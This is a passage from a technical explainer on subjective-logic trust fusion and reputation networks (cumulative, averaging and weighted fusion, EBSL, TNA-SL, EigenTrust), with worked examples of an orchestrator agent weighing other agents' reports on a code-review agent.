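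b = (b₁·u₂ + b₂·u₁)/k, d = (d₁·u₂ + d₂·u₁)/k, u = u₁·u₂/k, where k = u₁ + u₂ − u₁·u₂

For the reports from B and C:

- k is 0.28 + 0.28 − 0.28 × 0.28 = 0.4816
- belief is (0.72 × 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.28)/0.4816, or about 0.84
- disbelief is 0
- uncertainty is 0.28 × 0.28/0.4816, or about 0.16

O's opinion of X is now (0.84, 0, 0.16), which contains 10.3 units of evidence, twice the 5.1 units from B alone. The projected probability rises from 0.86 to 0.92, so O can accept a potential loss about 11 times the potential gain, up from six times.

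O can fuse the reports in any order, and a vacuous opinion doesn't change the result. Jøsang's judge, who trusted one witness, distrusted another and knew almost nothing about a third, gets (0.8135, 0, 0.1865) by fusing all three testimonies. That is almost the same as the (0.81, 0, 0.19) she derived from the trusted witness alone. The formula doesn't contain the constant 2 from the conversion between evidence and opinions, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of constant as long as all the reporters used the same one.

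Discounting limits the evidence B can supply to 8 units, but fusion adds evidence across reporters, so ten with the same record could supply up to 80. Ten reports like B's would give O an uncertainty of 0.04 and a projected probability of 0.98. As the number of such reports grows, the uncertainty approaches zero.

### What independence requires

Adding evidence is correct only if the opinions are independent. Jøsang takes this to mean, at a minimum, that nobody's opinion counts twice. The reporters must have observed different events. If B and C had both graded the same 18 reviews, O would count each review twice. O would make the same mistake if C had never used X and was repeating what B told it, or if both reports reached O through one intermediary.

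The reporters' errors must also be independent, which is easier to overlook. Suppose, as before, that each report has a 0.8 chance of being genuine and is otherwise worthless. If B and C fail independently, the probability is 0.64 that both reports are genuine, 0.32 that exactly one is, and 0.04 that neither is. Averaging over these cases gives a projected probability of about 0.95 for X. If B and C always fail together, the probability is 0.8 that both reports are genuine and 0.2 that both are worthless, and the projected probability for X drops to 0.88.

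Cumulative fusion gives 0.92, between the two. This is somewhat low for two reporters that fail independently and too high for two that fail together. When reporters fail together, the error grows as more are added. O's estimate should never exceed 0.9, since there is always a 20 per cent chance that every report is worthless, but cumulative fusion would take it past 0.9 with the second report and eventually close to 1. Agents that run on the same underlying model may well fail together, even if each has tested X on its own projects.

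### Averaging and weighted fusion

Jøsang (2009), in *Fission of Opinions in Subjective Logic*, recommends a different operator for observers who have assessed the same evidence and may have interpreted it differently. Averaging fusion takes the mean of their evidence instead of the sum:

b = (b₁·u₂ + b₂·u₁)/(u₁ + u₂), d = (d₁·u₂ + d₂·u₁)/(u₁ + u₂), u = 2·u₁·u₂/(u₁ + u₂)

Averaging two reports of (0.72, 0, 0.28) now gives (0.72, 0, 0.28), however often O repeats the calculation. O needs this result if B and C graded the same 18 reviews and agreed on all of them. If C had instead noticed bugs that X missed in three of the reviews, C's report would be (0.75, 0.15, 0.1), which discounting turns into (0.6, 0.12, 0.28). Averaging it with B's gives (0.66, 0.06, 0.28) and a projected probability of 0.8.

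Averaging counts a vacuous opinion as a report of zero evidence, which lowers the mean amount of evidence. If O averages (0.72, 0, 0.28) with the vacuous opinion it derives from a stranger's report, it gets (0.56, 0, 0.44), and its estimate for X falls from 0.86 to 0.78. Ten strangers' reports would lower the estimate to 0.59 without adding any evidence against X.

Weighted belief fusion corrects this by giving each opinion a weight of 1 − u. The fused favourable evidence is

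r = [r₁(1 − u₁) + r₂(1 − u₂)]/[(1 − u₁) + (1 − u₂)]

and the unfavourable evidence follows the same pattern. A vacuous opinion has no weight, so the strangers no longer matter. According to van der Heijden, Kopp and Kargl (2018), in *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic*, the operator suits a large variety of sources that are usually uncertain but very certain in specific cases. A group of specialist checkers that examine the same program would fit that description: a tool that looks for concurrency errors may have nothing to report about most programs and a great deal to report about a few. However, each source in effect sets its own weight by how certain it claims to be. O should discount the opinions first, so that the weights reflect its own records of the sources as well.

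In many real cases, the reporters' evidence partly overlaps. B and C might each have graded 18 reviews, of which 12 were the same. Jøsang notes that a mixture of cumulative and averaging fusion can handle partly dependent opinions, but it needs an extra parameter for the degree of dependence. If the reporters sent lists of the reviews they had graded, O could avoid the parameter by counting each of the 24 distinct reviews once. Shared errors are harder to handle because lists of reviews would not reveal them.

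### Reports that contradict each other

Now suppose C reports 18 failures in 18 reviews. After discounting, O's opinions are (0.72, 0, 0.28) from B's report and (0, 0.72, 0.28) from C's. Cumulative fusion gives about (0.42, 0.42, 0.16), with a projected probability of 0.5. The uncertainty falls from 0.28 to 0.16, just as it did when B and C agreed.

The totals are correct as a count of evidence. An agent that fails half its reviews would produce them, and O would know more about it after two reports than after one. But the results would almost never divide this way by chance. If 18 of 36 reviews are correct and B and C each receive 18 at random, the probability that B gets all the correct ones is about one in nine billion. One of the reporters may be lying or unable to judge reviews, B and C may have given X different kinds of work, or someone may have replaced the model behind X in the meantime.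 In each case, O would be wrong to treat the reports as 36 samples of one success rate.

O can use Bayes' rule to work out roughly what to believe instead, assuming again that each report is genuine with probability 0.8 and that a worthless report is equally likely to show any number of successes from 0 to 18. It is then almost impossible that both reports are genuine. There is a 44 per cent chance that only B's is, a 44 per cent chance that only C's is, and an 11 per cent chance that neither is. X is therefore probably either excellent or useless. The chance that X gets more than nine in ten reviews right is about 40 per cent, but under the Beta distribution for the fused opinion it is only about one in 4,000.

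Both calculations give 0.5 for the next review, so the fused opinion does no harm if O has only one decision to make. But its low uncertainty wrongly suggests that O has little left to learn. A few trial reviews would nearly settle the question, because B and C predict opposite results.

O also cannot tell from the fused opinion that B and C disagreed. If B and C had each reported nine correct reviews and nine faulty ones, O would have had (0.36, 0.36, 0.28) from each, and cumulative fusion would again have given (0.42, 0.42, 0.16). O therefore has to measure conflict before it fuses the reports.

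Habib, Ries and colleagues (2012), in *Fusion of Opinions under Uncertainty and Conflict*, propose such a measure. They describe an opinion by its average rating t, which is the favourable share of the evidence, and its certainty c, which corresponds to 1 − u. For two sources that matter equally to the user, the degree of conflict is

DoC = |t₁ − t₂|·c₁·c₂

The DoC is 1 if two completely certain sources contradict each other, and 0 if they agree or if one is completely uncertain. For B and C it is 1 × 0.72 × 0.72, or about 0.52. If both had reported nine successes and nine failures, it would be 0. Habib and colleagues first average the opinions, then multiply the certainty by 1 − DoC and report the DoC alongside the result. Averaging B's and C's reports gives (0.36, 0.36, 0.28), which the correction changes to about (0.17, 0.17, 0.65).

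They argue that strongly conflicting opinions show that the underlying information is not representative. If one source calls a company's customer support excellent and another calls it terrible, the first request has an even chance of going well. The second and third requests will probably go the same way as the first, so it would be wrong to predict confidently that half the requests will go well and half badly.

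They illustrate the effect with invented ratings of two cloud-computing providers. Users and experts rate one provider very poorly, while its own questionnaire and published statements are very favorable. The rival gets good ratings from all four sources. Without the correction, the disputed provider scores 0.79 and its rival 0.77. The correction lowers these scores to 0.50 and 0.74.

The first ranking arose largely because the disputed provider's questionnaire had a certainty of 0.99. That is equivalent to 198 units of evidence, compared with 11 for the users and 18 for the experts. Discounting the provider's opinion of itself would have removed much of the problem before anyone measured conflict. Habib and colleagues recommend discounting when a source's reliability is in doubt, but their example does not include it.

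The correction also lets one hostile report make O much less certain about a good agent. Habib and colleagues limit this effect by averaging the degree of conflict over all pairs of sources. If ten reporters each have a certainty of 0.72, one dissenter would reduce the fused certainty by about 10 per cent, compared with 52 per cent if there were only two reporters. They chose to reduce certainty in direct proportion to conflict because it is simple, and they did not test the method against real outcomes. O also cannot tell from the degree of conflict who is wrong. It could lower its trust in reporters that disagree with the rest, but a coordinated group could then make it distrust an honest minority.

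Consensus and compromise fusion represents conflict in the fused opinion. It keeps whatever belief the sources share and then divides the remainder. Where two sources favour different answers, the operator assigns belief to "one of these two". Suppose one debugging agent has a belief of 0.8 that the database caused an outage, and another has a belief of 0.8 that the network did, each with an uncertainty of 0.2. The fused opinion gives 0.64 to "database or network", 0.16 to each of them separately, and 0.04 to uncertainty. A human engineer would know to check both and would not be misled about which cause is likelier. For a yes-or-no proposition, "one of these two" covers every possibility and so counts as uncertainty. B's and C's contradictory reports would fuse to (0.20, 0.20, 0.60).

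Contradictory evidence means something different again when the proposition concerns a single event. Jøsang gives the example "Oswald killed Kennedy". Someone who assigns 0.5 to belief and 0.5 to disbelief in it is ignorant of the answer and has not discovered a frequency of one half. For such propositions, Jøsang converts as much belief and disbelief into uncertainty as possible while keeping the projected probability the same. If B and C had been reporting on whether one software release contained a backdoor, this step would turn (0.42, 0.42, 0.16) into (0, 0, 1), the opinion O started with.

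### Dempster's rule and belief constraint fusion

Dempster–Shafer theory combines sources with Dempster's rule, which multiplies their belief masses, discards every product in which the sources contradict each other, and rescales the rest to sum to 1. In 1984 Lotfi Zadeh published an example in which the result looks absurd. Jøsang retells it as a murder case with three suspects. One witness gives 0.99 to Peter and 0.01 to Paul, and the other gives 0.99 to Mary and 0.01 to Paul. The only product without a contradiction is 0.01 × 0.01 for Paul. Rescaling turns that 0.0001 into 1, so Paul's guilt becomes certain under the rule even though both witnesses thought it very unlikely.

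Jøsang blames the inputs, because neither witness admits any uncertainty. He moves 0.01 from each witness's main suspect to "don't know" and compares the rules again:

| Suspect | Witness 1 | Witness 2 | Dempster's rule | Cumulative fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter | 0.98 | 0 | 0.490 | 0.492 |
| Paul | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| Mary | 0 | 0.98 | 0.490 | 0.492 |
| Don't know | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

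Paul is no longer judged guilty. It is still disturbing that a shift of one percentage point in each testimony can change his guilt from certain to very unlikely.

When two sources agree, the rules differ much more. If both hold the opinion (0.9, 0, 0.1), Dempster's rule gives (0.99, 0, 0.01) and cumulative fusion gives (0.947, 0, 0.053). Each source's opinion represents 18 successes, so the fused opinion should represent 36. The cumulative result does, while Dempster's represents 198. Dempster's result makes sense when the sources report on a single fact. If each of two independent witnesses has a 0.9 chance of knowing the fact, the chance that at least one knows it is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. O is estimating X's success rate by counting outcomes, so it should use cumulative fusion.

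In his 2013 draft, Jøsang uses Dempster's rule for a different purpose and calls it belief constraint fusion. He reuses Zadeh's numbers for Alice and Bob, who are choosing between three films. Alice strongly prefers the first and Bob the third, and each would accept the second but not the other's favorite. The rule picks the second film with certainty, which is sensible here because it is the only one that neither rejects. Belief now stands for a preference or requirement, and uncertainty for indifference. Two AI agents that must agree on one software library for a shared project could combine their requirements this way. If no library would satisfy both, the formula correctly gives no answer, because it divides by zero. O should not use the operator for reports about X, because they are evidence of how X performs, not constraints on it.

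### Dogmatic opinions

A source that reports no uncertainty also causes trouble in cumulative fusion. With u₁ = 0, k equals u₂ and the formulas reduce to b = b₁, d = d₁ and u = 0, so the other opinion has no effect. Suppose nine agents with records like B's each report 18 successes for X, giving O 46 units of favourable evidence after discounting. If O then fuses this with one undiscounted message of (0, 1, 0), its opinion of X becomes (0, 1, 0).

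Two dogmatic opinions, which have no uncertainty, make the 2001 formula divide by zero. Jøsang interprets uncertainty as room for influence, so two parties that have none cannot reach a consensus. Later definitions take a weighted average of the dogmatic opinions. A 2017 extension to many sources still divided by zero when two or more dogmatic opinions met an uncertain one. Van der Heijden and colleagues corrected this by discarding every non-dogmatic opinion in this case, because a dogmatic opinion represents infinite evidence and any finite amount is negligible beside it. The correction is mathematically consistent, but two messages that carelessly report zero uncertainty would make O discard everything else it knows about X.

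Discounting normally prevents this, because it caps the evidence any one report can contribute. Dogmatic opinions can still arise, however. An operator might list an in-house agent as fully trusted, with the opinion (1, 0, 0). A program might round an uncertainty of 0.004 down to zero. A programmer might enter a classifier's output of 0.97 as a belief of 0.97 with no uncertainty.

O should therefore set a floor on u. When an opinion's u falls below it, O raises u to the floor and shrinks b and d in proportion. A floor of 0.01 limits each opinion to 198 units of evidence, which avoids division by zero but doesn't stop one message from dominating. The hostile report would still bring O's estimate for X down to 0.19. If O discounted the message using a record of eight confirmed reports, the message would contribute only 8 unfavourable units and the estimate would be 0.84. The floor guards against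 errors in the data, but O still needs discounting to keep claims in proportion to the reporter's record.

### Three or more reports

With cumulative fusion, O can add reports one at a time as they arrive. With most of the other operators, the result depends on the order. Suppose O averages two favourable reports of (0.72, 0, 0.28) and one unfavourable report of (0, 0.72, 0.28). The mean of all three sets of evidence gives a projected probability of 0.62. If O averages the two favourable reports first and then adds the unfavourable one, it gets 0.50. If the unfavourable report is in the first pair, it gets 0.68. When O averages in sequence like this, the last report always receives half the total weight, so an agent could gain influence by waiting to report.

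The remedy is to collect all the reports and fuse them in one calculation. For averaging fusion, O divides the total evidence by the number of reports. van der Heijden and colleagues supply definitions for the operators that lacked them:

- For weighted belief fusion, O multiplies each report's evidence by 1 − u, adds up the results, and divides by the sum of the weights. They prove that their formula for opinions is equivalent to this.
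- For consensus and compromise fusion, O takes the lowest belief that any source assigns to each answer as the consensus. It then works out the compromise from what remains, across all the sources at once, and rescales it so that the total is 1. No equivalent statistical model exists to check this against. They show only that it always yields a valid opinion and that it matches the earlier definition for two sources.
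- For belief constraint fusion, O applies Dempster's rule to the belief masses, which works in any order. Base rates are the exception, and O averages them in one step with weights of 1 − u.

For single events, they advise O to fuse all the evidence cumulatively and convert belief and disbelief into uncertainty only at the end. Converting after every report would give the latest source too much influence.

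They compare the operators on three opinions with a base rate of 0.5: (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2).

| Operator | b | d | u | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 0.651 | 0.209 | 0.140 | 0.721 |
| Cumulative, for a single event | 0.442 | 0 | 0.558 | 0.721 |
| Averaging | 0.509 | 0.164 | 0.327 | 0.673 |
| Weighted | 0.562 | 0.146 | 0.292 | 0.708 |
| Consensus and compromise | 0.629 | 0.182 | 0.189 | 0.723 |
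| Belief constraint | 0.738 | 0.184 | 0.078 | 0.777 |

The projected probabilities differ by about 0.1 at most, while the uncertainties range from 0.08 to 0.56. Choosing the wrong operator might therefore have little effect on an orchestrator that only ranks agents by P, but it would greatly change the behavior of one that uses u to decide when to run more tests.

### Matching operators to situations

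O cannot tell from the opinions alone which operator is right, because the same opinions can come from shared or separate evidence. O also needs to know how the reporters got their information.

| Operator | Use it when | Example among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | Reporters saw different events and fail independently | B and C used X on separate projects |
| Cumulative, then maximum uncertainty | Independent evidence concerns a single event | Agents report whether one release contains a backdoor |
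| Averaging | Reporters judged the same evidence and know about equally much | Two agents graded the same 18 reviews |
| Weighted | Reporters judged the same evidence but some know far more | Specialist checkers examine one program |
| Conflict-aware averaging | Disagreement about the same evidence should lower certainty | Users contradict a developer's claims about its agent |
| Consensus and compromise | Sources favour different answers and O wants to keep them open | Debugging agents blame different components |
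| Belief constraint | Agents state requirements for a joint choice | Two agents must agree on a software library |

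## Chains and networks of recommendations

So far O has had its own record of every reporter. In a larger system, B may never have used X but may know another agent, C, that has. O then depends on a chain of trust from O to B to C to X. Every link except the last is referral trust. O trusts B's reports about other agents, and B trusts C's. The last link, C's opinion of X, is functional trust, because X is the agent that will review the code.

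### How a chain weakens a report

Suppose B has confirmed eight of C's reports and refuted none, so B's trust in C is (0.8, 0, 0.2), the same as O's trust in B. C reports (0.9, 0, 0.1) on X. Applying the 2001 discounting rule twice gives a belief of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.576, so O's opinion of X is about (0.58, 0, 0.42). This opinion has a projected probability of 0.79 and contains 2.7 units of evidence, compared with 5.1 if B had tested X itself. A third intermediary with the same record would lower the belief to 0.46, and ten intermediaries would lower it to below 0.1. All the lost belief becomes uncertainty, so a very long chain leaves O with little more than its base rate.

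O can multiply from either end of the chain, so B could discount C's report itself and pass on (0.72, 0, 0.28) without changing O's result. However, if B repeats C's (0.9, 0, 0.1) as its own experience, O discounts it only once and credits X with 5.1 units instead of 2.7. O also doesn't learn that C was involved, which matters if C's report also reaches O by another route.

Longer chains also extend referral trust beyond the skill it was based on. O's record of B consists of eight reports about code reviewers, but B is now reporting on how well C judges reviewers, which takes a different skill. Subjective logic treats all referral trust as one kind that carries over from link to link. O could keep a separate record of how B's recommended reporters turn out, but it would probably grow slowly.

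### Counting the same trust twice

Suppose two agents, C and D, have each tested X on 18 different reviews and report (0.9, 0, 0.1). O knows both only through B, which trusts them fully. O can do the calculation in two ways.

- If O fuses the two reports first, it gets 36 successes, or (0.947, 0, 0.053). Discounting this once by its trust in B gives about (0.76, 0, 0.24), with 6.3 units of evidence and a projected probability of 0.88.
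- If O discounts each report first, it gets (0.72, 0, 0.28) twice. Fusing these gives about (0.84, 0, 0.16), with 10.3 units and a projected probability of 0.92.

Both reports depend on B's judgement of who is reliable, but the second calculation uses O's trust in B twice, as if O had two independent reasons to believe them. C and D are like two reporters that always fail together, so the correct probability is 0.88, as in the first calculation. The mistake would lead O to risk losing 11 times what it could gain, instead of seven times.

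The error grows with the number of agents behind B. With ten agents, fusing first gives 0.90 and discounting first gives 0.98. Someone who controls B could exploit this by placing many fake reporters behind it. Methods based on maximum flow are designed to limit this attack.

In algebraic terms, discounting does not distribute over fusion. With ⊗ for discounting, ⊕ for cumulative fusion, x for O's trust in B, and y and z for the two reports,

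x ⊗ (y ⊕ z) ≠ (x ⊗ y) ⊕ (x ⊗ z)

The same failure let B exceed its ceiling by splitting one report into several. Distributivity also fails on the other side:

(x ⊕ y) ⊗ z ≠ (x ⊗ z) ⊕ (y ⊗ z)

When several agents vouch for the same reporter, the order in which O discounts and fuses their opinions changes how much evidence it ends up with. Suppose ten agents, each with eight confirmed reports and none refuted, fully trust C, and C has tested X 18 times. If O discounts C's report along each of the ten paths and then fuses the results, it gets 51 units of evidence, because each path reuses the same 18 tests. If O first fuses what the ten agents say about C and then discounts C's report once, it gets 14.4 units.

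These problems multiply in a network with many layers. *PaTAS* (Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues, 2025) attaches an opinion to every neuron of a neural network, discounting each input by trust in the corresponding parameter and then fusing the results. It uses averaging fusion because cumulative fusion adds evidence with every input, which drives wide layers towards dogmatic opinions. For example, cumulative fusion of one hundred inputs of (0.72, 0, 0.28) would reduce the uncertainty to 0.004. Averaging keeps it at 0.28, but would discard real evidence if the inputs were independent.

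### Trust network analysis with subjective logic

*Trust Network Analysis with Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, Pope and Hayward, 2006) proposed a method, TNA-SL, for deriving trust from all the paths that connect two parties. The method requires a canonical form, which is an expression in which every link appears exactly once. This form exists if the graph consists only of series and parallel parts.

The calculation then shrinks the graph step by step. Discounting combines two links in series into one, and fusion does the same for two parallel links. In the example with C and D, O first reduces each route from B to X to a single link, then fuses the two links, then discounts the result by its trust in B. This is the correct order, and it gives (0.76, 0, 0.24).

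Many graphs can't be reduced this way. Suppose O has records of both B and C, B and C have each tested X, and B also vouches for C. O can then reach X through B, through C, or through B and then C. O's trust in B appears in two of these paths, as does C's opinion of X, and no rearrangement removes the repetition. TNA-SL removes the path with the most uncertainty, in this case by deleting B's opinion of C, and computes the result from the other two. O then can't use what B knew about C, even if B had checked hundreds of C's reports.

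The full version of the method lists every path, tries every subset that forms a series-parallel graph, and keeps the subset with the least uncertainty. With 20 paths there are about a million subsets, so the method also has a faster, approximate version.

Jøsang and Bhuiyan, in *Optimal Trust Network Analysis with Subjective Logic* (2008), tested an alternative called edge splitting, which divides the evidence in a shared link among the paths that use it, without deleting anything. O could split its eight confirmed reports from B into two sets of four. Each set gives an opinion of (0.67, 0, 0.33), and O could use one opinion to discount C's report and the other to discount D's. C's and D's reports would then contribute 3 units each, for a total of 6, which is close to the 6.3 from the correct calculation.

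Jøsang and Bhuiyan applied edge splitting to the three-path graph, with every opinion set to (0.9, 0, 0.1). They varied the share of evidence that went to each path and found that the final uncertainty was lowest, at 0.105, when the path through both intermediaries received no evidence. TNA-SL gives the same result by deleting that path. They concluded that TNA-SL is optimal but acknowledged that they had tried only one set of opinions.

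*On the Optimality of Trust Network Analysis with Subjective Logic* (Park, 2014) gives counterexamples to the optimality of TNA-SL. In one, the best split gave an uncertainty of 0.28, while TNA-SL gave more than 0.4. In a test of a million random sets of opinions for the same graph, some split beat TNA-SL in 22.61 per cent of them. When no opinion contained disbelief, the figure was 16.52 per cent.

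A split can help because discounting gives diminishing returns. If O has confirmed 200 of B's reports, it can assign a few of them to another path while barely weakening the first. The improvement may be tiny, though, and in one of Park's counterexamples the uncertainty falls only from 0.144 to 0.141. Park also reports that TNA-SL is suboptimal in 92.33 per cent of cases where every opinion has zero belief, and says he could not find the cause. This result is probably an error, because with zero belief in every link, every path yields the vacuous opinion however O splits the evidence, so no split can do better than TNA-SL.

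Park's counterexamples refute the general claim, but both sides define "optimal" as having the lowest uncertainty, which is a poor test of accuracy. Using all three paths in Jøsang and Bhuiyan's example without splitting anything would lower the uncertainty to 0.08 by counting evidence twice. Choosing paths by low uncertainty also favours reporters that claim a lot of evidence, whether or not they have it. Neither study compared the derived opinions with known reliability.

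Both methods also have trouble with loops. If B vouches for C and C vouches for B, edge splitting doesn't work until O deletes a link. Canonical form removes only the dependence that appears in the graph, so it can't correct for mistakes that C and D might share because they derive from the same model.

### Scaling evidence instead of opinions

Škorić and colleagues trace these difficulties to a mismatch between the two operators. Fusion adds evidence, but discounting multiplies belief. Their evidence-based subjective logic (EBSL) keeps fusion and replaces discounting with multiplication of the evidence itself. If B reports r successes and s failures, O accepts

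g·r successes and g·s failures

where g is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on O's trust in B. They leave the choice of g open. The simplest option is O's belief in B, which they also test. With g = 0.8, B's 18 successes become 14.4 and O's opinion of X is (0.88, 0, 0.12).

This rule distributes over fusion, since 0.8 × 18 + 0.8 × 18 equals 0.8 × 36. O gets 28.8 units from C and D whichever calculation it uses, and B gains nothing by splitting a report. Distributivity on the other side still fails. O must therefore combine everything it knows about a reporter before it discounts that reporter's evidence. EBSL's procedure for whole networks always does so:

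1. O starts with its own record of each agent.
2. It adds every other agent's record of that agent, scaled by O's current trust in whoever supplied it.
3. It repeats the second step, starting each time from the original records, until the results stop changing.
4. It uses the final trust values to scale all the reports about X and adds them up.

Loops of recommendations need no special treatment. Suppose B and C have each confirmed eight of the other's reports, and O has confirmed eight of B's but has no record of C. O accepts 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 units of B's evidence about C, which gives it a belief of 0.76 in C. It then accepts 0.76 × 8 = 6.1 units of C's evidence about B, bringing the total in B's favour from 8 to 14.1. Further rounds bring the total to 14.2, where it stays.

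Škorić and colleagues prove that O can never have more evidence about an agent than all the direct records of that agent contain. The process can oscillate on some specially constructed networks, but it settled in all their tests on real data.

They first compared the methods on a network of seven users. User 1 wants to judge a proposition on which only user 7 has evidence. User 1's trust in user 2 is based on 400 favourable and 300 unfavourable observations, and user 2's trust in user 3 is based on 10 favourable and 5 unfavourable ones. Two interlinked routes lead from user 3 to user 6, and every link on them has 500 favourable observations and no unfavourable ones. User 6's trust in user 7 is based on 5 favourable and 5 unfavourable observations. The table shows the favourable and unfavourable evidence that reaches user 1. In the last column, every link in the network has 10,000 favourable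 observations.

| Method | User 7 reports 10 for, 90 against | User 7 reports 10 for, 900 against | 10,000 for on every link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 rule, one link deleted | 0.03 / 0.28 | 0.004 / 0.32 | 1,999 / 0 |
| 2001 rule, with double counting | 0.07 / 0.58 | 0.007 / 0.66 | 2,764 / 0 |
| EBSL, g = belief | 4.2 / 37.5 | 4.2 / 374.9 | 9,998 / 0 |
| EBSL, g = square root of belief | 6.5 / 58.1 | 6.5 / 580.9 | 9,999 / 0 |

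If user 7's unfavourable evidence increases tenfold, the amount reaching user 1 also increases tenfold under EBSL, but by only about an eighth under the 2001 rule with one link deleted. Škorić and colleagues also tested a version of EBSL in which g is proportional to the favourable evidence, which makes the rule distributive on both sides. This version ignores unfavourable evidence about the reporter, and it passed on almost no evidence in the first two cases.

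Škorić and colleagues then used records of 44,796 data transfers among 10,364 nodes of the file-sharing network Tribler, grouped into 200 clusters. EBSL settled after 47 rounds with g equal to belief and after 24 with g equal to the square root of belief. With the 2001 rule, the same procedure had not met the stopping criterion after 1,000 rounds. This shows that EBSL is practical on a network of that size. The test could not show whether its scores are right because, as they note, there was no ground truth to compare against. They left attacks for future work.

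The EBSL paper treats the large amount of surviving evidence as an advantage of EBSL, but it's less clear that user 1 should accept that evidence. User 1's only direct contact has a record of 400 favourable and 300 unfavourable observations, yet user 1 accepts about 42 of user 7's 100 observations. The 500 favourable observations on the middle links remove almost all the doubt from the first two links, and nearly all the remaining discount comes from user 6's record of user 7.

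The same effect appears in a chain of agents that each have eight confirmed reports. C's 18 reviews contribute 13.7 units to O through two intermediaries, and they would still contribute 13.5 through a hundred. Under the 2001 rule, they contribute 2.7 units through two intermediaries and practically none through a hundred.

### The lost ceiling

Under the 2001 rule, O's trust in B limits B's contribution to 8 units of evidence. EBSL removes that limit because it multiplies B's evidence by 0.8, so the result keeps growing as B reports more. The table compares the evidence O accepts when reporters claim only successes for X, with g equal to O's belief in the reporter.

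| O's record of the reporter | Successes claimed | 2001 rule: units, P | EBSL: units, P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 confirmed, 0 refuted | 18 | 5.1, 0.86 | 14.4, 0.94 |
| 8 confirmed, 0 refuted | 1,000 | 7.9, 0.90 | 800, 0.999 |
| 2 confirmed, 16 refuted | 18 | 0.2, 0.55 | 1.8, 0.74 |
| 2 confirmed, 16 refuted | 1,000 | 0.2, 0.55 | 100, 0.99 |
| No record | 1,000 | 0, 0.50 | 0, 0.50 |

A reporter that O has refuted 16 times out of 18 can bring O's estimate to 0.99 by claiming 1,000 reviews. Škorić and colleagues accept this in principle, arguing that a fraction of infinite evidence is still infinite. They exclude dogmatic opinions, which represent infinite evidence, and warn that opinions close to full belief are dangerous. But EBSL still allows a claim of 1,000 reviews because it is finite.

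Loops make the problem worse. In the example where B and C vouch for each other, O's belief in B settles at 0.88. If C claimed to have confirmed 1,000 of B's reports instead of eight, that belief would rise to 0.998, although O knows C only through B. EBSL excludes agents' opinions of themselves to reduce self-promotion, but B can get around this by having C vouch for B.

The two rules make different assumptions about how B fails. EBSL with g = 0.8 assumes that a fifth of B's reviews went missing and the rest reached O intact. The 2001 rule gives the right average for a reporter whose reports are either all sound or all worthless. For such a reporter, O's estimate should never exceed 0.9, but EBSL gives 0.97 for the reports from C and D. If dishonest reporters are a concern, an orchestrator has good reason to keep the 0.9 cap.

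O could combine the two approaches by limiting how many observations it accepts from one agent about another, then scaling them. With a limit of 20, B could contribute at most 16 units. O would have to apply the limit to B's total across all its messages about X, and also to agents' reports about each other's reliability. The limit would also discard genuine evidence from reporters with long records.

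*Trust Assessment in Online Social Networks*, by Liu, Yang and colleagues, proposes a three-valued subjective logic that also computes trust in arbitrary graphs. The logic uses a generalization of the Beta distribution that allows more than two outcomes.

### EigenTrust

EBSL took its iterative procedure from flow-based reputation systems. One of the best known is EigenTrust, which Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks. Each agent rates every other agent by subtracting its bad experiences with that agent from its good ones, and replaces negative results with zero. It then divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that the trust it gives out adds up to 1. An agent's global score is the total trust it receives, weighted by each giver's own global score.

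Suppose B divides its trust equally between C and X, C gives all of its trust to B, and X divides its trust equally between B and C. The scores must satisfy

B = C + X/2, C = B/2 + X/2, X = B/2

If the scores sum to 1, the solution is B = 4/9, C = 3/9 and X = 2/9. A program can find it by starting with equal scores and redistributing them repeatedly. The loops cause no double counting because each round redistributes a fixed total of trust. A group whose members trust only each other could still accumulate trust that flows in, so EigenTrust returns a fixed share of the total in every round to agents chosen in advance as trustworthy.

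X's score of 2/9 is a share of the network's trust, not the probability that X will review code correctly. In a network of 200 agents, the average score would be 0.005 even if every agent were excellent. O can use the scores to rank agents but not to decide whether the best one is good enough.

The scores also don't represent uncertainty. If B has had good experiences only with X, it gives X all of its trust, whether it has seen one successful review or a thousand. Because negative totals are replaced with zero, an agent that failed B 50 times gets the same score as one that B has never used.

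Škorić and colleagues included a related flow-based method in their seven-user test. It gave a score of 0.501 when every link had 10,000 favourable observations and no unfavourable ones. The method represents missing experience as neutral trust of one half, and this missing experience dominated the result because the network had few links.

### When agents keep exchanging opinions

The methods above start from fixed records. Agents that work together for a long time might instead update their opinions after every conversation and pass on the updated versions. Alvim, Knight and Oliveira (2024) simulated the simplest case in *Opinion Update in a Subjective Logic Model for Social Networks*. Two agents repeatedly report their opinions to each other, and each discounts the other's opinion and fuses it with its own. Neither makes any new observations.

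In one simulation, both agents start with the opinion (0.6, 0, 0.4), which projects to 0.8, and each trusts the other with a belief of 0.5. They already agree, so a rational update should leave their opinions unchanged. With cumulative fusion, both estimates climb towards 1. Each agent's evidence grows from 3 units to about 33 after 20 exchanges, although the two started with only 6 units between them. With averaging or weighted fusion, both estimates drift down to 0.5, because discounting removes some evidence in every round and no new evidence replaces it.

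Alvim and colleagues also expected an agent's estimate to move towards the other agent's without overshooting it. When the agents start at 0.6 and 0.9, cumulative fusion again moves both estimates to 1, and the other two operators move both to 0.5. None of the three operators has the properties they wanted.

Alvim and colleagues also simulated disagreements about single facts, using cumulative fusion. If the agents hold equally strong opposite opinions and trust each other fully, both end up undecided. If one opinion is stronger, both agents adopt a moderate version of it if they started close enough together, but become completely certain of it if they started far apart. These results cover two agents with fixed trust, and Alvim and colleagues did not derive a general rule for when each outcome occurs.

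Scaling evidence wouldn't solve this problem by itself. If the two agreeing agents used EBSL's rule with g = 0.5, each exchange would multiply their evidence by 1.5, and after 20 exchanges each would have nearly 10,000 units. EBSL's network procedure avoids this because it returns to the original records in every round and uses the updated opinions only as weights. Agents can do the same by storing first-hand observations separately from what others have told them and passing on only the observations, labelled with the agent that made them. O can then recognise C's 18 reviews when they arrive through both B and D, if neither B nor D has removed or changed the label.

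## Collecting evidence and using scores among language-model agents

Every calculation so far began with a count, such as B's 18 correct reviews. To get such a count for language-model agents, O has to decide what makes a review correct, who may judge it and how long the result stays relevant. O then has to turn the resulting opinion into a decision. Several research groups have built systems that do parts of this, mostly with the beta reputation model or something simpler.

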